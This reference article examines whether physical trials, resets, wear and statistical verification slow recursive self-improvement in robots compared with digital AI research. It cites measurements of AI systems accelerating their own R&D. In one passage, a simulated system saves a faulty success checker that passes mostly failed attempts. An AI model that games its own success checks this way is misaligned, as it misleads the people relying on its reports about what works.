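# How physical hardware could limit the speed of recursive self-improvement in robots and other embodied AI

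## Self-improvement loops and where a robot body enters them

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves the way it improves, so that later improvements come more easily or faster. Most writing on the subject concerns software, where AI helps write the code and run the experiments behind the next AI. Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a humanoid. Its improvement depends at least partly on physical work that takes time, such as moving arms, returning objects to where they started, and building the next robot.

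The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument doesn't establish how long each cycle would take.

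### Learning a grasp, and learning how to learn grasps

Plain self-improvement only makes a system better at its tasks. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, illustrate this with a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. A person might show the arm the recovery motion it lacks. The system might refit its world model, the learned model that predicts the result of an action, so that it stops mistaking a light touch for a firm hold. Or it might save a recovery that worked and reuse it. Any of these would improve the arm's grasping, but the way it learns would stay the same.

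The system could instead change how it picks which failed attempts to study, or how it decides that a grasp has succeeded, and that change can help with objects the arm has never touched. For full recursion, Luo and colleagues also require that what the system learned from earlier repairs help it revise its learning procedure, and that the part that does the revising then help improve itself.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this distinction in *Who Improves the Robot?*. A system passes if its new learning procedure produces a better robot across tasks than its old one did, given the same starting robot, experience and budget. They surveyed the literature in October 2026 and found no system that passes. Luo and colleagues likewise found no physical study that isolates a gain due to recursion.

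A month later Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, tried both steps on a simulated six-axis arm controlled by a language model with frozen weights. The system could rewrite only the text given to the model, which contained rules for acting and facts about the arm, each supported by a cited measurement. Plain self-improvement worked. In 99 test episodes on kinds of task the arm had not practised, it passed 18 to 42 more with the rewritten texts than with the starting text.

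In the recursive step, the system rewrote its own instructions for writing such texts. On the first attempt, it filled them with operating tips for this particular arm, so it was learning the grasp again. Yang and Xu then banned anything specific to the robot, and one rewrite was kept. The texts written with it scored higher, but with three runs per method the difference could be noise. Everything ran in a physics simulator, so the experiment also doesn't show how much robot time recursion would take.

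### How a robot learns a task

In most of these systems, the part that learns is the policy, the controller that turns what the robot senses (camera images, joint angles, perhaps an instruction in words) into its next movement. The policy is usually a neural network trained with some mix of demonstrations, rewards and corrections, often all three.

In a demonstration, a person steers the robot through the task by remote control and the network learns to reproduce the recorded movements. Small errors then accumulate, and if the gripper drifts into a position that no demonstration covered, the network may not have learned a good movement for it. In reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, the robot tries the task itself and the outcome is scored, say 1 for a stable grasp and 0 for anything else. On a real robot, a person, a hand-written check or a learned detector has to judge every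 attempt, and a wrong verdict can reinforce the wrong movement. With corrections, the robot runs on its own while a person watches and takes over when it errs, which yields training data for the situations where the robot makes mistakes.

Between attempts, the robot and the scene must be reset to a usable starting state. A simulator can do this with a line of code, but when a physical robot is learning to fold a shirt, for example, someone has to crumple the shirt again or engineers have to give the robot a routine for doing it.

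Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, combined all of this in *π*0.6*. They started from a policy trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and had robots attempt the real task while people labelled the outcomes and sometimes stepped in. A second network learned from these records to estimate how far the robot was from success at each moment. The policy then trained on both good and bad attempts, with each movement labelled by whether it had helped. On the job, it was instructed to produce helpful movements.

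The trial counts allow a rough estimate of robot time, though people still did the labelling and resets. For folding T-shirts and shorts, one round took 300 attempts on four robots, with a limit of 200 seconds per attempt. If every attempt used its full time, that is about 17 robot-hours, or a little over four hours of elapsed time, not counting resets and retraining. Two such rounds raised the number of items folded per hour by about half. Assembling cardboard boxes took 960 attempts a round with a limit of 600 seconds each, or up to 160 robot-hours. Output per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

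### Four loops

Training a policy is one of several ways an AI system can help improve itself, and each involves the robot's body at a different point. The durations below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Loop | One turn | What must physically happen | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI proposes a change to an algorithm, a training run or a program; computers run it; tests score it; the next version keeps what worked | Nothing new, since the chips and the power supply already exist | Seconds to months |
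| Robot-learning | Reset the scene, run the policy, judge the result, revise the policy or the way it learns | Robots move in real time, objects go back to their places, parts wear | Minutes to days |
| Robot-design | AI proposes a body and trains a controller for it; a workshop makes and tests the body; the results inform the next design | Printing or machining, assembly, calibration, bench tests | About a day for a printed hand; probably months or more for a production robot |
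| Production | Robots and factories make more robots, factories and chips, which join the work | Mining, transport, construction, assembly | Months to years |

The division into four loops is this reference's own, and other authors divide them differently. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three loops, all concerned with the computing behind AI: better software, better chip designs, and more chips. Robots appear only in the last, as the labour that builds and runs the chip factories. Zhou and colleagues also describe three loops (carrying out a task, updating what the robot can do, and updating how it learns), but all of them fall inside the table's robot-learning loop. Chip design doesn't fit neatly into any of the table's four rows, because the design work happens on computers but factories must then adopt the new technology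 and produce a stock of chips, which Forethought expects to take many months.

The software loop has the widest range of cycle times. In 2025 Forethought estimated that training a new leading model takes about three months and that later fine-tuning is much quicker. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord gives a time as short as seconds for an AI that redesigns its own scaffold, the program wrapped around a model to organise its work. Ord doubts that this fastest version would go far by itself, because a fixed model that keeps rewriting its scaffold changes only a small part of what makes it capable and would probably run out of gains soon.

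*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports how long the robot-learning loop takes without a person running it. Coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) first built automatic routines for resetting the scene and checking the outcome, with human feedback. The agents then ran the trials, read the logs and rewrote the training code on their own. With one robot, they took roughly five hours to master pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, and more than an hour and a half to master inserting pins into holes 4 millimetres wide. Each figure covers many turns of the loop, so a single turn can take minutes. Physical trials took up only part of that time, because the robot stood idle while the agents read, wrote code and waited for the language model to respond.

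The physical part still separates this loop from the software loop. Researchers can pause, replay or reset a digital environment. A robot gets a partial and noisy view of what happened, so a change needs repeated trials before anyone can tell whether it helped. Luo and colleagues add that practice changes the conditions for later trials, because grippers wear and calibration drifts, and restoring earlier software does not repair objects the robot has broken.

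The robot-design loop can be quick at small scale. In *House of Dextra*, Fay, Djapri and colleagues (2025) designed and built a working robot hand in under 24 hours. A search program generated about 2,000 designs and tested them in simulation, using a controller that could already operate many different hands. Search and fine-tuning took about six and a half hours of computing. The remaining time went to 3D-printing the parts, assembling them with off-the-shelf motors, tuning the motor control and putting the hand to work. For comparison, Richardson, Grüninger and colleagues (2025) report in *ISyHand* that their printed hand can be assembled within four hours from about $1,300 of materials.

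These are prototypes, and a hand is a small part of a robot. It is also debatable whether anyone has closed this loop. *House of Dextra* went from simulation to bench tests, but closing the loop would also require feeding the bench results into the next search. In *Task2Hand* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent generates hand designs, checks them and trains controllers for them within set bounds, but a person decides the next design direction. Moreover, a better hand speeds up the next round of design only if it helps with that round, for instance by gathering better data or assembling the next hand.

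The production loop meets that condition almost by definition, since the output of one turn is labour for the next. It also has the longest turns. Forethought says a new chip factory takes years, and Ord says it takes decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips.

### Generation time and doubling time

The durations in the table are generation times, meaning the time that one full turn of a feedback loop takes. Ord takes the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and illustrates it with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel between them. With a louder speaker, the volume rises more in each step, but each step still takes the same time.

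To compare loops one also has to know how much each turn adds. Doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, combines the two:

D = T / log₂(gain per turn)

Here T is the generation time, and the gain per turn is capability after the turn divided by capability before it, so a 5% improvement is a gain of 1.05. The logarithm gives the number of doublings in one turn, which is usually less than one. A loop that doubles its input every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds.

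A slow self-improvement loop can keep up with a fast one only if it gains much more per cycle. In a hypothetical example, a loop that runs once a week and improves capability by 5% each time completes 104 cycles in two years. Capability doubles every 14 weeks or so and grows about 160-fold over the two years. A loop that runs once every six months completes only four cycles in that time, so it would have to multiply capability by about 3.6 per cycle to match. At 5% per cycle, its capability would grow by only about 22%.

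The example assumes that the gain stays at 5%, which is a strong assumption for robots. Some measures of capability, such as success rate, have a ceiling. The clothes-folding robots of Amin and colleagues already succeeded more than 90% of the time after one round of practice, and the second round mostly made them faster. The two rounds together raised output by about half, or roughly 22% a round. If each round took a week in total, which is a guess, the formula would give a doubling time of about three and a half weeks. That trend can't be extrapolated over a year, because arms and cloth can move only so fast.

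Generation time, the time each turn of the loop takes, matters separately from doubling time. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however much each turn adds.

### Which loops need a body

Once the computers are in place, the software loop can complete a cycle without a robot or a factory. The robot-learning loop needs a robot body to gather evidence, although simulation may supply some of it. The robot-design loop requires building a body to test whether the design works, and the production loop requires many bodies.

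It is harder to tell whether a slow loop can hold back a fast one. This can happen only where the fast loop needs something the slow one supplies. An AI that is getting better at proving theorems doesn't need measurements from a gripper, but it may well need more chips, which come from the production loop. An AI that is working out how robots should learn to grip will eventually need to observe a robot trying. The answer for any fast loop depends on how much of its next improvement relies on a slower loop, and whether anything else could replace what the slower loop supplies.

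People who think about this tend towards one of three views. The first is that embodied AI can improve no faster than its physical trials allow, because knowledge of the physical world has to be gathered in real time, with machines that wear out. The second is that digital self-improvement will run ahead without robots, and far more capable software will later help robot bodies catch up. The third is that the production loop, in which robots build robots, will start slowly because each cycle takes a long time, then compound as each generation adds to the workforce that makes the next.

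## The view that physical trials set the pace

A robot can gather evidence only as fast as it can move. After each attempt, a person or a program has to judge the outcome, reset the scene and deal with anything that broke. On the view that physical trials set the pace, the time these steps take determines how fast embodied AI can improve itself, however good the software becomes, because a new grasping method has to be tried with a real gripper before anyone knows whether it works.

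Physical trials sometimes show that a guess based on stored data is wrong. Luo and colleagues describe EndoRSI, a project in which a coding agent supervised by people improved how an endoscope robot inserts its instrument. Stored data supported one insertion strategy, but trials on a benchtop stand-in for the body ruled it out. Over four rounds of revised policies, successful insertions rose from 2 of 21 attempts to 17 of 21.

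The reviews by Luo and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues both lay out research programmes for reaching recursion on robots. Neither group argues for a speed limit, but their reviews contain most of the premises needed to argue for one, and the case is strongest when built from them.

### Why each turn takes longer on a robot

A software agent that edits a program can usually test the result quickly and repeatably. Judging whether a robot's attempt succeeded is less reliable, and one mistake can spread. If a detector passes a grasp that slipped, the next policy may learn to repeat the slip, and the same detector will pass the repeats. Luo and colleagues cite a simulated system, SEAR, in which one run saved a faulty success checker for later use. Of the 699 attempts the checker then passed, 91% had failed. That run finished with a 4.6% success rate, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two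 sister runs without the checker. Labs can audit verdicts, or relabel data once they find a fault, but both take time.

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, measured how often automatic judges are wrong. They collected 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources and asked 13 vision-language models whether each attempt had succeeded. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures it identified correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts made contact, no model scored above 0.60. The models also tended to call unclear attempts successes, which can put failed attempts into training data labelled as successes.

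These numbers may soon be out of date. The models tested included GPT-4o but none from the GPT-6 generation, and cropping the picture to the region that decides the outcome raised the best model's score by about two points. For a narrow task, engineers can also build a dedicated check, as *ENPIRE* did for pin insertion. Unreliable verdicts are a bigger problem for a robot that practises many tasks with nobody to build a check for each one.

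The most obvious constraint is robot time. Testing a change to a program takes some computing, but testing a change to a robot's learning procedure takes a whole course of practice, because finding out whether the new procedure is better requires training a policy with it and watching that policy work. In FIERCE, one of the real-robot studies in the review by Luo and colleagues, each variant took 300 practice attempts per task, not counting initial training, calibration, resets or the final test. At that rate, testing fifty variants on one task would take 15,000 attempts, or more than ten days of continuous operation on one robot at one minute per attempt.

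Some of the delay, however, comes from computation. Luo and colleagues discuss an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, as a robot controller. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, the model's deliberation took up about 90% of each run, and one manipulation trial took over an hour. Faster computing would shorten those trials with no change to the robot. On some other robots in the same evaluation, protective stops and overheating motors ended trials early, and faster computing would not have helped.

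Resets add time to every trial. The robot has to start from a scene comparable to the last one, or comparing the two results means little. If putting things back takes as long as the attempt, the robot gets half as many attempts per hour. A robot can save people some of this work by learning to undo its own actions. RoboClaw, a two-armed mobile robot in the same review, pairs each task with a movement that reverses it. Collecting the same amount of data by hand took about 2.16 times as much human time. But learning a reset also takes physical trials, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a learned reset can fail.

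Wear and drift make old results go stale. A force limit that a robot learned with one gripper may be wrong for the replacement, even if the broader strategy (let go, back off, try again) still works. Some robot time therefore goes on re-checking what the system already knew. Luo and colleagues express the trade-off as an inequality. Building something reusable, such as a reset routine or a library of repairs, pays off only if

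Σᵢ (sᵢ − mᵢ) > C₀

Here C₀ is what it takes to build it, sᵢ is what the i-th use saves, and mᵢ is the upkeep for that use, all in the same unit, such as robot-hours. The sum stops when a change of task, scene or hardware makes what was built obsolete. For example, a hypothetical routine that takes 40 robot-hours to build and saves half a robot-hour net per use has to last for more than 80 uses to save time overall. None of the studies they surveyed estimates these quantities, so nobody knows how often the savings exceed what building and upkeep take.

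Because some damage is permanent, a careful lab limits what each trial may do, moves from guarded trials to ordinary ones, and re-checks its safeguards when the controller changes. Zhou and colleagues note that risk accumulates over rounds, including rounds whose changes the system later rejects. If the chance of a harmful event in round k is at most δₖ, the chance of at least one in K rounds is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K. To keep the total risk within 5% over 50 equally risky rounds, a lab that relies on this bound has to hold each round to 0.1%. That probably means gentler movements and more checking, and so fewer trials per day.

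### The record of past revisions grows slowly

These constraints affect recursive self-improvement most. A system that improves how it learns must learn from a record of earlier changes to its learning procedure and their results. Luo and colleagues argue that this record grows more slowly than the recorded movements used in reinforcement learning, because each entry requires at least one full round of learning, judged by physical trials.

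In Amin and colleagues' shirt-folding work, one round of practice took up to 17 robot-hours and gave the policy 300 labelled attempts, each with many movements to learn from. A system trying to work out which learning procedures are good would get one data point from the whole round, or arguably half of one, since a fair comparison needs a second round under the old procedure. A hundred such rounds would take about 1,700 robot-hours, or two and a half weeks of nonstop running on four robots.

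The record has to include the failures too. Luo and colleagues warn that keeping only accepted changes would make the reviser look more reliable than it is, and would discard the evidence of when a repair doesn't apply. So robots have to spend time testing bad ideas as well as good ones, though simulation or stored recordings may rule out some of the bad ones first.

### The better the robot, the longer the check

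Suppose the old robot succeeds 90% of the time and the revised one 95%. The usual statistical standards allow a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists and ask for an 80% chance of catching a real one. Under those standards, the number of trials each version needs is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For 90% and 95% this comes to about 430 trials per version. At a minute per trial, including the reset, testing both versions takes about 14 hours on one robot. For 99% and 99.5% it comes to about 4,700 trials per version, or about 6.5 days for both.

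In both comparisons the revised robot fails half as often as the old one. The second check takes longer because most of the information comes from failures, and a reliable robot rarely fails. When the old robot's failure rate f is small, confirming that a revision has halved it takes about 47/f trials per version. If the old robot succeeds 99.9% of the time, that is 47,000 trials per version, or about two months of continuous testing for the pair.

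By the same formula, detecting an improvement in success rate from 50% to 90% takes fewer than 20 trials per version. Navasardyan and colleagues note that researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials. That is enough to detect an improvement of this size but far too few for the later ones.

An unreliable judge makes the check longer still. With a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the measured difference in success rate is only 54% of the true difference, so the five-point gap between 90% and 95% would appear as 2.7 points. If the judge errs equally often on successes and failures, the number of trials needed per version rises from 430 to about 4,200, and the check takes nearly six days instead of 14 hours.

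Safety checks run into the same difficulty with rare events. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had language models write manipulation programs for a simulated two-armed robot, and accepted a program only if it succeeded 95% of the time with no safety aborts (emergency stops by a monitor). On the hardest task, the candidates completed 78 to 95 of 100 episodes but triggered 3 to 16 aborts. Even 100 episodes without an abort would show only that the true abort rate is below about 3.6%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,700 consecutive episodes without an abort.

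The same statistics apply to software, but its trials can run much faster. If a test takes one second and a thousand copies run at once, the 9,400 trials for the harder comparison take about ten seconds.

Several methods can reduce the time needed to test a robot. A sequential test assigns more trials to the comparisons that are hard to settle, and Luo and colleagues cite one, AnyRank, that needs up to 50% fewer hardware trials than earlier rigorous methods. Finer measurements, such as how long a fold took or how far a pin missed, can provide more information per trial than a pass or fail result. Running trials on a fleet of robots in parallel would shorten the elapsed time without reducing the number of trials.

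It is also unclear whether every step needs a careful check. Luo and colleagues discuss a synthetic pushing task in which the most conservative statistical gate let through no updates, and always adopting the latest update led to better learning than either of the two gates tested. Other evidence in the review favors checking. When an agent kept rewriting the software around a simulated robot's model, accepting every rewrite made the robot worse within a few rounds. Accepting only rewrites that beat the current version raised success on unseen tasks from 51% to 67%, using 100 trials a round, far fewer than the formula would require for small gains. So a lab may be able to use rough checks at each step and a thorough one occasionally, at least while improvements are large. Much of the case for a slow pace depends on how often the lab can skip the thorough check, which is an open question.

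### What would count as recursion

Zhou and colleagues grade self-improving robots on a scale from L0 to L5. They ask whether a change affects the robot's abilities or the procedure for improving them, and whether the gain carries over to other tasks.

| Level | What the system changes by itself and keeps | Where the gain has to appear |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, or only changes that depend on people correcting or labelling | No requirement |
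| L1 | What the robot can do: its learned models, memory, skills or control code | The same task |
| L2 | Also the procedure that improves it | The same task |
| L3 | What the robot can do | Other tasks |
| L4 | Also the procedure that improves it | Other tasks |
| L5 | As L4 | Other tasks, with each revised procedure producing a better robot than the one before |

A task here is a sequence of skills. Picking a cup off a table is the same task as picking it off the top of a cabinet, but having to open the cabinet first makes it a different task. The scale counts only what the system does for itself. People labelled the outcomes for the shirt-folding robots, so those robots would be at L0 despite their gains.

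The L5 row is their test for recursion, which also has a formal version. Write Φₖ for the improvement procedure after k rounds, S for a starting robot together with its experience, and J for a score on tests that the system cannot read, train on or alter. In simplified form, every revised procedure must satisfy

J(Φₖ(S)) > J(Φₖ₋₁(S))

with the same budget on both sides and the score taken across tasks. Using the same S matters because a later robot may score higher just because it started out better or had more data. The system must also have made the revision itself, on the basis of what happened when a robot acted, either in the real world or in a physics simulator.

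Luo and colleagues propose a two-round experiment to isolate recursion. It tests the "improver", the part of the system that revises the learning procedure. In round one, the researchers take two copies of the improver, one with what it learned from earlier repairs and one without. Both copies receive the same new failures, and each writes a learning procedure. The researchers then train a fresh robot policy under each procedure, with equal resources, and score the two policies using an outcome check that neither copy can alter. If the experienced copy's policy does better, the improver has learned something from past repairs.

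In round two, the experienced improver revises itself twice, once with the knowledge it has acquired and once without it. Each revised improver writes a learning procedure, and a fresh policy trains under it. The improver revised with the knowledge has to beat both the one revised without it and the unrevised improver from round one.

That makes four policies trained on hardware. At FIERCE's 300 attempts each, they would need about 1,200 attempts, or 20 hours of robot time at one minute per attempt. This estimate assumes that less demanding screening has already narrowed each improver's proposals to a single candidate, and it leaves out resets and the final tests. Testing the four policies at 430 trials each would add about 29 hours. One repetition would then take one robot about two days, and ten would take about three weeks. A convincing result would require several repetitions and several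 kinds of failure. The improver would also have to build up its repair record beforehand, which may well be the slowest part.

### Is the missing demonstration evidence of a limit?

Both reviews find plenty of physical self-improvement, some of which already helps later learning. In ACCRUE, a study that Luo and colleagues include, carrying small networks over from one task to the next cut real-robot training time on later tasks by 31% to 68.5%. Luo and colleagues also list fifteen robot systems whose papers, names or project pages use the language of recursive self-improvement, and conclude that none meets either part of their test.

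PhysEvo's mechanism comes closest to recursive self-improvement. One of its agents revises a robot's tools and skills, as well as the diagnostic tools the agent uses to find faults. On a real arm, the system succeeded in 84% of 25 trials while still revising its skills. Nobody has run the same system with the diagnostic tools frozen, so it is unknown how much revising them contributed. Bai and colleagues call their method Skill-RSI, but they state that only the robot's program improves, while the model that writes the program and the way the model diagnoses faults stay fixed.

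The field is young, so the lack of a demonstration is probably weak evidence of a limit. The definitions and the proposed two-round experiment date from October 2026, and a well-equipped lab could run the experiment in days or weeks of robot time. The condition that Zhou and colleagues set also accepts results from a physics simulator, where grippers don't wear out and resets take almost no time. They still found no system that met it, so slow hardware can't be the whole explanation.

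Digital research gives some support to the view that physical trials set the pace. HyperAgents are agents that can rewrite the part of themselves that makes improvements. Luo and colleagues report that on reward design for a simulated four-legged robot, the median score was 0.372 when that part could change and 0.213 when it was fixed, with five runs of each. Researchers have run this comparison in simulation but not on physical robots, as one would expect if physical trials slow the work down. However, the digital results are also mixed. In AIDE², an agent that earlier rounds had improved took over directing further improvement, and it did about as well as the human-designed director (0.780 against 0.782).

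*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, November 2026) proposes that an agent practise in increasingly realistic virtual worlds until it can work in the physical one. The paper is a survey and conceptual framework, and it does not demonstrate recursion. Dong, Xia and colleagues find that most of the work they reviewed achieves self-improvement, but that few systems make a recursive update. They consider recursion demonstrated only when a changed improvement process outperforms one that was kept fixed.

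Yang and Xu attempted a demonstration with their simulated arm and its rewritable texts, and graded it on the L0 to L5 scale. They claim L3 for the plain self-improvement. Their evidence for L4 is the one rewrite of the instructions that the system kept, but the data are not enough to show whether it helped. All three new runs with the rewritten instructions led to better texts for the arm, compared with one of three with the original instructions. If the rewrite had made no difference, a result at least this favourable would still occur with probability 0.15 on one set of test tasks and 0.10 on the other.

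The attempt did not show L5, and it failed a safety criterion fixed in advance. The arm touched the table in two test episodes with texts from the rewritten method and in none with texts from the original method. The contacts came from a finger part that sits 12 millimetres below the fingertip position reported to the model, so the system could not observe the hazard.

Verifying improvements was still difficult and slow in this simulated experiment, even though it involved no wear or manual resets. Much of the difficulty came from noise, since two identical runs of the same task ended differently about a quarter of the time. With 33 test tasks run once each, Yang and Xu estimated that they could reliably detect only gains of about 25 percentage points. Running every task three times lowered that to 14. Episodes averaged 52 seconds under the starting text, about the same as the one-minute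 physical trial assumed above.

This evidence supports the claim that physical trials lengthen each turn of the robot-learning loop, especially for a robot that already works well and is improving by small steps. It does not establish a fixed speed limit, because how fast capability doubles also depends on the gain per turn, which neither review estimates. A revision that takes a robot from 50% to 90% success needs only about half an hour of trials to confirm, so physical trials would slow progress much less if better software kept producing revisions of that size.

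## The view that digital self-improvement runs ahead without robots

On the second view, large improvements to a robot's software will come from AI research that involves no robots. Researchers improve AI systems by writing code, running experiments on chips and interpreting the results, none of which requires a robot. If AI systems take over this work, each one can help build a better successor, and slow physical trials will delay only the development of robots.

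AI research is clearly mostly digital, but it is less certain that AI systems can do all of it or that software can keep improving with a limited supply of chips.

### Why software would go first

In a Forethought paper on the three feedback loops behind AI computing, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill expect AI to automate software research first, then chip technology, then chip production. AI companies can generate the training data for software research themselves and watch their own staff do the job. Software research also has the shortest cycle, so a company in a hurry gains most by automating it.

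Chip technology covers the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Specialists outside the AI companies pass much of the skill to one another, and engineers have to run physical experiments on hardware. Chip production comes last because it requires advanced robots for mining, construction and factory work, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

| Loop | Main delay in each turn | Chance that the loop speeds up by itself | Possible growth in effective compute |
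|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model, less for later fine-tuning | About 50% | About 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to make a stock of chips | About 65% | About 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Effective compute counts both the chips and how efficiently software uses them, so software that gets the same result with half the computing doubles effective compute. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the probabilities don't account for human obstacles such as regulation.

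The 50% for software depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If that number is r, and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. This is because the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort, while the AI doing the research gets through twice as much work per day. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below.

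Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 by Davidson and Houlden, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both accelerating progress and progress that nearly stops. At 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. If the first took three months, ten would take about 19 months, compared with 30 months at a steady pace. At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, so with the same three-month start, the fourth would take more than five years.

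Forethought describes three scenarios that differ in how long the main process must wait for physical production. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in making chips. In the bumpy one, software progress slows after about a thousand-fold gain, and later acceleration needs better chips and perhaps more factories. In the gradual one, progress speeds up only once all three loops are running, so it depends on robots from the start.

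The paper also gives two reasons why the slowest part of a loop might not set its speed. The first is that AI would automate the quick parts first, then use the gains to shorten the slow ones. The second is that some slow parts, such as gathering data from physical experiments, contribute little to software progress. The second reason is plausible for a language model but much less so for a robot's policy, where data from physical trials may be most of what is missing.

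### How fast digital research is moving

The best-known measure of digital progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, and the model usually finishes them several times faster.

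In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

The trend is better established than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes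 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Time horizons also leave out much of what researchers do. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR's human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges the whole piece of work than when an automatic test scores it. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

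OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the real research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

A success rate just under half on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a wider gap at 80% reliability, where horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from tasks that were impossible as set, an objection Naam discusses, but ordinary research is evidently messier than the benchmark.

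OpenAI's percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over and don't measure how much faster research as a whole is going. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, says overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at the company still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

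Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three measures, including the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was.

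"Led" means the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. No category of work was fully autonomous. The measure also relies on Claude's ratings of Claude's work, and it doesn't account for how much each task contributes to progress. If the remaining 74% includes the most important decisions, the research could still move at close to human speed.

None of these three measures shows whether AI itself is improving faster. METR examined that question directly, with access to Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, and METR observed no bottleneck that would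 stop further acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the assessment that matters most for this view.

The evidence supports the view in the near term, since digital research is speeding up and did not need better robots first. The evidence is weaker for the claim that the speed-up will spread to robots. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A robot's attempts are harder to judge automatically, as Navasardyan and colleagues found.

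### The digital loop also needs hardware

Software research doesn't need robots, but it does need chips. An AI company can run more copies of its AI researcher, but each copy uses chips, and so do its experiments. If promising ideas can only be tested with large training runs, most of the added copies will spend their time waiting, much like researchers in a robotics lab with many ideas and one robot arm.

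Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts part of this argument. If AI systems built their own successors, the pace would depend on how much computing was available and how quickly they found more efficient ways to use it, so the supply of chips and electricity might become the limit. AI agents already use a lot of computing. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI researchers use as much as $23,000 of coding-agent time a day.

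Estimates differ on how much a fixed supply of chips holds research back. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic has also estimated that doubling overall progress through higher productivity would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this estimate is far too pessimistic. It guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project implies about eight times.

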